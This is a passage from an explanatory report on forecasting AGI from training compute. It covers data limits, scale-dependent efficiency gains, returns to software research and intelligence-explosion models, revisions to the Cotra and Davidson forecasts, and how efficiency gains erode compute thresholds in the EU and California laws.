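| Lightly filtered web text | 24 trillion | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl before 2023 | 240 trillion | 2 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^29 |
| High estimate of all web text | 500 trillion | 8 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^30 |

Grok 4's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is more than is worth using on four passes over the heavily filtered set. Developers who train smaller models for longer need even more text. The Direct Approach's estimate of 3 × 10^32 FLOP would take about 32,000 trillion tokens, more than 60 times the highest estimate of web text in the table. If AGI needed that much pre-training by current methods, developers would run out of data long before they finished training. Reinforcement learning uses compute without using up web text, which is one reason total compute can keep growing.

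Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that if AI systems took over AI research, a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it. It distinguishes the amount of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills it teaches. Limits on any of the three could delay the point at which AI matches human researchers. The limited amount and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs, and there is far more code to learn from than examples of good judgement about which research to pursue.

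After that point, Forethought expects the amount of data to matter much less. Better software achieves the same capability with less data and compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving data quality would become harder, because developers can now draw on human experts but would eventually need better examples than any expert could provide. AI systems might produce these by thinking for longer or by working on problems with checkable answers.

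New methods could also make AI systems that do research temporarily worse at it. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written so much about it, and nobody would have written about an architecture that an AI system had just invented. The system could generate its own tutorials and examples, but that takes compute. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the length of the period of rapid progress.

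The forecast is that the resulting systems will learn other jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. That would be enough for a system that learned as efficiently as a person, though companies might refuse to share the recordings. The forecast depends on AI research finding a learning method that efficient. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved.

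The September experiment points to another weakness in such forecasts. If better data produced most of the measured progress, extrapolating it assumes that data will keep improving at a similar rate, which may not happen. Filtering, for example, can remove each bad page only once. Forethought accepts that data quality may account for much of the past gain. It expects a one-time slowdown when progress requires better data than human experts can provide, but does not expect this to stop progress from accelerating afterwards.

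It treats a shortage of compute as a separate and potentially more serious problem, because some improvements work only when training runs keep growing. In practice, shortages of data and compute are hard to separate, because a developer who runs out of good text can repeat it, train ensembles or generate more, all of which use additional compute.

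## Whether research can find large savings without more compute

Researchers need compute to find better training methods, because they have to test each idea in training runs. If developers could no longer add chips, efficiency might therefore improve more slowly too. But some researchers think AI systems that do AI research could find savings so quickly that progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips.

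### Why small tests can mislead

Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small test can also make a good idea look bad. Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to C^0.15, where C is training compute. The method breaks even at 10^20 FLOP, then reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 at 10^21 FLOP and 8 at 10^26 FLOP. A team that tests only at 10^18 FLOP would drop it. One test at 10^21 FLOP takes as much compute as 1,000 tests at 10^18 FLOP, and slightly poor tuning could still hide a gain of 1.4.

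Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find as well as more valuable. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with compute. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have outperformed LSTMs so clearly at current scales that researchers could hardly have missed it.

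### How much compute past innovations took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. (He is not the Barnett behind the Direct Approach.) For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware they ran on.

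Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, which can be checked without training a whole model. Testing them can still require many chips. The tests of ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory among chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

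The FLOP used for the other innovations grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's whole training run used.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. A limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

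His totals leave out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. More careful researchers might have used less, though. He also counts every innovation equally, regardless of how much compute it saved. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but researchers needed much larger training runs to show how well it scales.

### When better AI speeds up research

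In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and accelerate it without any new hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, AI researchers take half as much compute to run, so the same chips can run two of them. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then 1.1, and progress speeds up. Extending that sequence gives infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

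Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson measure this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 3, each takes 63 per cent as long, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer.

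Savings can be large even without an explosion. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. But this calculation assumes AI can already do all of AI research, so the savings would reduce the compute needed for the first AGI only if AI research is easier to automate than most other cognitive work.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks mainly at the compute needed to run models, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms,

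r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The table compares this with other estimates, most of which he collected from earlier work.

| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Efficiency of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| All AI software (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1 to 4 |
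| All AI software, with hardware fixed (Eth and Davidson) | – | 0.5 to 2 |

Eth and Davidson lower their estimate in the last row because compute was growing throughout the period they studied. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Researchers may also have found the easiest improvements at each new scale, and with a fixed stock of hardware they would have no new scales to explore.

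Forethought estimates how much growing compute contributed, using an earlier version of Gundlach's results. Training efficiency improved about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it did, but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Dividing each rate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives r of about 1.4 and 0.7, on opposite sides of the threshold. The comparison is rough because Tadepalli's figure mainly covers the years after 2022. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

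### Compute as a second input

The toy model treats research as something AI workers can do without running experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make research effort depend on both labour, L, and compute for experiments, K:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights and all quantities starting at 1.

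| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers join. With σ = 2, it has no ceiling.

The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour cannot sustain an explosion. An explosion would then happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could also have produced the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

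They estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

With K measured in FLOP, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. With K measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all. The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as models grew.

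The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. An Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies that in 2024 OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the ratio changed, it could badly distort the second estimate. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's close fit to the data is not strong evidence that it is right.

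### Ways around a shortage of compute

Eth and Davidson expect large numbers of AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. They could find bugs before a run starts, choose ideas more carefully, stop a run once the result is clear, and compare each result with all earlier ones. They could also work on improvements that need little training, such as better prompts and software that lets models use tools. More efficient training would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, though this helps less if experiments have to grow with the best models to stay useful.

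Smaller experiments are probably the most important of these possibilities. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But extending the curve of a known method is easier than predicting whether a new method will keep its advantage at scale. Kaplan's rule for splitting compute shows that even careful extrapolation can fail. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement in extrapolating from small runs lets a company test more ideas but does not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

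Scale dependence could limit progress even if experiments were free. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, in which capability depends on the quality of methods, A, and training compute, T, as

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Better methods help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until developers get more compute, however good their methods become.

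Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks most models of a software explosion leave out this link between progress and training compute. His higher estimate of past efficiency gains raises r, but the scale dependence of those gains lowers it. He leans against an explosion because he expects strong compute bottlenecks. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year at about 15 per cent. But he thinks AI systems might speed up progress through better data, such as training problems for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale.

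Forethought points out that scale dependence also makes the past a poor guide. It may have slowed progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP, but each new scale may allow new methods to work. If developers had already scaled training runs to 10^32 FLOP when AI took over research, the AI might find many methods that do not work at 10^27 FLOP. An explosion could then happen without further growth in compute, but only after a very large increase.

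Another limit is that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, eliminating one of them only doubles efficiency. Some components also have limited room for improvement. A program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's speed can become at most twice as fast. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the most likely result is a series of growth spurts, with the fastest progress on tasks where AI can easily check the results.

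### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Developers report that AI is doing much more of their research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

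According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only overall shares, so he could not use the task list or individual ratings in his own estimates. The developers' figures measure activity or the quality of individual decisions. They do not show how much faster training efficiency is improving, because more code, for example, does not mean proportionally more discoveries.

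*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises the index by about 6.5 points. The calculation assumes that better methods have the same effect and that r is 1. For progress to continue at the same pace, those 6.5 points would also have to raise research productivity by a factor of e, or about 15 per cent per point.

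Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For the feedback to be self-sustaining, research productivity would have had to rise by 15 per cent per point, or about ninefold in total. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or about 9 per cent per point, and even that is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The feedback therefore does not seem to be self-sustaining yet, though it appears to be getting stronger.

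This conclusion depends heavily on r. The calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. The fourfold gain would then be enough, but the twofold gain, at about 4 per cent per point, would not. Ho's figure may include savings that depended on growing compute, so it could overstate what research alone can achieve.

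In Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, an explosion requires AI to become able to do more kinds of research task and to do them with less compute. Both are necessary because the tasks that still need people would otherwise limit progress, and because the same chips have to cover more work as AI takes on more tasks. The returns to each have to exceed 1, and he estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency.

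He ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published estimates, and 49 per cent of the runs led to an explosion. He stresses that this is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs, and knowing its true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The four estimates of that rate he combines range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest, from Gundlach's team, includes only improvements that do not depend on scale. Used alone, it would put the returns at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

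The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so an explosion could be harder to start than the simulation suggests. It could also be easier, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing which ideas to test.

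## Combining requirement, supply and efficiency into a forecast

In a compute-based forecast, AGI arrives when the effective compute of the largest training run passes the amount that AGI requires. A forecaster has to estimate the requirement, R, the effective compute of today's largest run, E, and the factor g by which effective compute grows each year. The wait in years is then

T = log₁₀(R/E) / log₁₀(g).

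The top of the fraction is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the bottom is how many orders of magnitude developers cover in a year. The growth factor g is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency.

### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

Suppose the gap is seven orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and training methods stay the same, developers close the gap in 12.6 years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year, and they close it in 6.8 years. Both rates come from Epoch AI's data, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The table also includes a slower rate of 2.5-fold, from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, and gaps a thousand times smaller and larger.

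| Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 2.5× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 25.1 | 18.0 | 9.7 |

A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.9 years at the fastest growth rate and 7.5 years at the slowest. Switching from the slowest rate to the fastest matters more, moving the date by nearly 11 years for the middle gap. But the requirement is uncertain by more than a factor of a thousand. Many estimates fall between 10^28 and 10^35 FLOP, a range of seven orders of magnitude that moves the date by 6.8 years even at the fastest rate.

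R and E also have to be based on the same training methods. Cotra's median requirement, about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is based on the algorithms of 2020, so a forecaster has to convert Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP into the compute needed to get the same result with those algorithms. If efficiency improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's run was equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The remaining gap is 5.4 orders of magnitude, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in late 2030.

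Byrnes estimates that most improvements to the learning method amount to only about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, which leaves a gap of 7.2 orders of magnitude. Effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year and close the gap in 2036. The efficiency rate affects both the size of the remaining gap and how quickly it closes.

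Both dates assume that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. In the first case, the 2030 run would use about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 about two years. In the second case, the 2036 run would use about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. That would require chip supply to grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade and one developer to use most of the world's chips for three months. Growth in physical compute would probably slow before then, so with slow efficiency gains, AGI would probably arrive later than 2036.

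### How the forecasts of 2020 and 2023 fared

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to a 2022 review by Astral Codex Ten. Davidson extended her model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By "readily" he meant that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

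Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development. In his simulation, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises. This speeds up research on chips and training methods, and economic growth brings in more money for training. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. In a simple version of the model with human investment alone, that increase took about eight years. In the full model, it took about five years with his best-guess inputs. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the median was about three years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

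Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gave, although he used the same distribution of requirements. Both dates now look late to many forecasters. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's newer data. The table shows the growth rates. Davidson's figure for physical compute is calculated from his other two.

| Yearly growth | Davidson's model | Epoch AI's data |
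|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 10.7× |

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten used Crox's comparison to review both forecasts. It concluded that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer, and were badly wrong about efficiency. It gives their rate for effective compute as 3.6-fold, which appears to be a mistake, since 3.6-fold is Epoch AI's rate for physical compute.

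The error was split more evenly than the review suggests. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for a little under three-fifths of the underestimate and physical compute for the rest. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude, correcting efficiency alone shortens the wait from 17.6 years to 9.2, while correcting only physical compute shortens it to 10.4.

Cotra warned that efficiency was the input she had studied least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which implies that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute one needed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AlexNet figure was too low for frontier AI, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target.

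Two critics raised this problem before the review. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the efficiency forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn expected faster progress than Cotra did, and objected to her use of single values for uncertain inputs. Using a range of values for efficiency would have made early dates look more likely.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have pushed Cotra towards a respectable-sounding date. The reader argued that if she had used a higher efficiency rate, she might have adjusted another input to compensate. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events. The reader thought this showed that she could have justified an earlier date in 2020. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that only one suitable study of efficiency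 existed at the time, so she had little freedom to choose that input.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes to get that date. Changing the growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040, under Davidson's default settings, to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. He calls the lower requirement the more debatable change.

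The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a judgement about what existing AI can do. Researchers can compare the forecasts' growth rates with what has happened since 2020, but they cannot confirm the compute requirement until someone builds AGI. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support because the people who hold that opinion have been watching the same trends.

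### Whether past efficiency gains will continue

The corrected efficiency rate of threefold a year is close to the 2.8-fold that Ho's team estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023. That period includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, which already included Transformers, so a forecaster who applies the full historical rate to later years may count part of the gain from that switch twice.

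In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models shows an efficiency gain of 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM and none when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If a forecaster combined the 63 per cent rate with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, the gap of seven orders of magnitude would close in 9.1 years instead of 12.6. If the compute requirement was estimated for Transformers, that forecast would be 3.5 years too early.

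Gundlach and colleagues criticise forecasts, including AI 2027's, that assume efficiency improves smoothly regardless of compute. If efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows those gains. As an extreme case, suppose efficiency improves threefold a year only because compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Efficiency is then proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.86. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Together they would take 9.2 years to close a remaining 1,000-fold gap, twice as long as if efficiency had kept improving threefold a year.

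Such a slowdown could follow a fall in investment. Alexander guessed in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten that a collapse in AI funding would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres and hire their researchers. A reader objected that investment in new chip factories would probably stop, so the amount of compute added each year would stay roughly constant. Existing data centres could support some further growth, but not the steady multiplication the forecasts assume.

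Evidence also suggests that efficiency has kept improving without another change as large as the Transformer. Mertens and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year for 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were already Transformers. Estimates that include reasoning training are often higher. Better training data and post-training may therefore have made a threefold rate about right for recent years, even if the older data do not justify it.

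A forecast should use a range of rates for efficiency gains because, as Forethought argues, scale dependence could make future gains faster or slower than past ones.

### Current forecasts and what they predict

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. The forecasts below have different targets, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

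| Forecaster | Date or probability | What the forecast covers | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crox, 2025 | About 2030 | AI able to do all economic tasks | Effective compute |
| Cannell, 2022 | 2026 to 2032 | AI that matches human intelligence | Compute used in learning |
| Alexander, 2026 | About two in three within 5 to 10 years | AI at least as smart as humans | Effective compute |
| Ege Erdil | 2055 to 2060 (median) | US economic growth above 5 per cent a year | Broader economic judgement |
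| Carmack, 2022 | 55 to 60 per cent by 2030 | "Signs of life" of AGI | Missing insights |
| Byrnes, 2025 | 5 to 25 years | A new, brain-like AI paradigm | Missing algorithm |

Alexander's figure is a rough calculation. He expects effective compute to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, and AI to improve about as much as it did in the previous three years, which he thinks would probably make it smarter than people. If progress is equally likely to fall behind this trend, match it or exceed it, AGI arrives within 5 to 10 years in two of the three cases. The equal weights are only a starting assumption.

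Alexander also argues from task length, which requires no estimate of FLOP. He estimates that AI and people do about equally well on six-hour tasks, and says that this length doubles about every five months. At that rate, AI would match people on tasks of three working months, or about 500 hours, in 32 months. The AI Futures team, which wrote AI 2027, guessed that AI could start to seriously speed up its own development once it can do tasks that take a few weeks to a few months.

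Extrapolating the trend in task length avoids estimating how much compute AGI needs, but it still depends on compute indirectly. Task length has grown while developers were adding compute and improving their methods, so a shortage of chips could slow this trend too. It also leaves open whether an AI that can do long software tasks could do most other work.

Economic targets can lead to much later dates, because an AI system might be able to do nearly all cognitive work years before companies adopt it widely enough to raise economic growth above 5 per cent. Erdil's late date is therefore compatible with AGI, as Davidson defines it, arriving earlier. Carmack's toddler-level target is much easier than AGI.

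### Leaders, followers and the use of savings

The forecasting formula assumes that developers use efficiency gains to train stronger models. If efficiency triples and a developer uses the same amount of compute, effective compute triples. If the developer instead uses a third as much compute, effective compute stays the same and the gap to AGI does not shrink.

So far, leading developers have mostly used savings from efficiency to build more capable models. Training costs for frontier models have risen about 3.5-fold a year even as efficiency improved. GPT-5's smaller training run was a partial exception, but OpenAI's total spending on compute for research still rose. Developers can use the savings from one run for experiments, answering users or training the next model.

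Developers have a reason to spend efficiency savings on more training as long as customers will pay much more for a better model. If a method halves the cost of a $500 million training run, the developer can save $250 million or spend the full amount and get twice the effective compute. A developer that saves the money risks falling behind one that spends it. If better models stopped bringing in enough extra revenue, developers might respond to cheaper training by spending less, which could slow progress towards AGI.

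Followers benefit because they can aim for a capability that already exists. If the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year, a tenfold drop takes about 2.1 years. Chip performance per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a training run falls tenfold, for example from $500 million to $50 million, in about 1.7 years. If training on a stronger model's outputs raises the yearly reduction in compute to 20-fold, as in MIRI's estimate of catch-up, a tenfold drop in compute takes only about nine months.

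However, leaders also keep increasing their effective compute. Suppose a follower always has a hundredth of a leader's effective compute. If both amounts grow 3.6-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's current level in 3.6 years. If they grow 10.7-fold a year, it takes only 1.9 years. Efficiency gains therefore make existing capabilities spread faster, even if the follower never gets closer to the leader's latest model.

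Followers with small budgets may benefit less than this calculation suggests, because scale-dependent methods reduce compute needs less in small training runs. A method that cuts the compute a leading company needs tenfold might cut a university's only twofold. If most new methods work this way, followers' share of effective compute will shrink, and they will catch up more slowly.

### Fixed legal thresholds

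Efficiency gains also change which models legal thresholds cover. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP, and the one in California's 2025 law on frontier AI is 10^26. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^25 in about 2.1 years. California's threshold would then no longer cover a new model with that capability. After another 2.1 years, the EU's threshold would no longer reliably cover one either.

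Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both exceeded the EU's training compute threshold, but that only GPT-4.5 exceeded California's. GPT-5 still does better on most benchmarks, so training compute is an imperfect guide to relative ability, even for two models that the same company released in the same year.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers use more compute. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. Its projection for 2030 ranged from 61 in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important. The projections count all versions built on the same pre-trained model as one, so a law that treats each version separately could cover more models.

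Regulators could raise or lower the threshold, depending on their aim. If efficiency improves threefold a year, they would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by 2030 to keep covering the capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the law would then cover many more models. Covering only models near the frontier would mean raising the threshold to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, assuming that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. This would exempt models as capable as those the law originally covered.

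A limit on training compute faces a similar problem. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a run at that limit in ten years would be equivalent to a run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. This is one reason the proposal would also restrict research on training methods. If efficiency at a fixed scale improved only 30 per cent a year, the equivalent would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would remain much more effective without restrictions on research.

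Forethought expects the opposite approach to be harder. A proposal called AI 2040 would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on training methods. But larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements easier to find.
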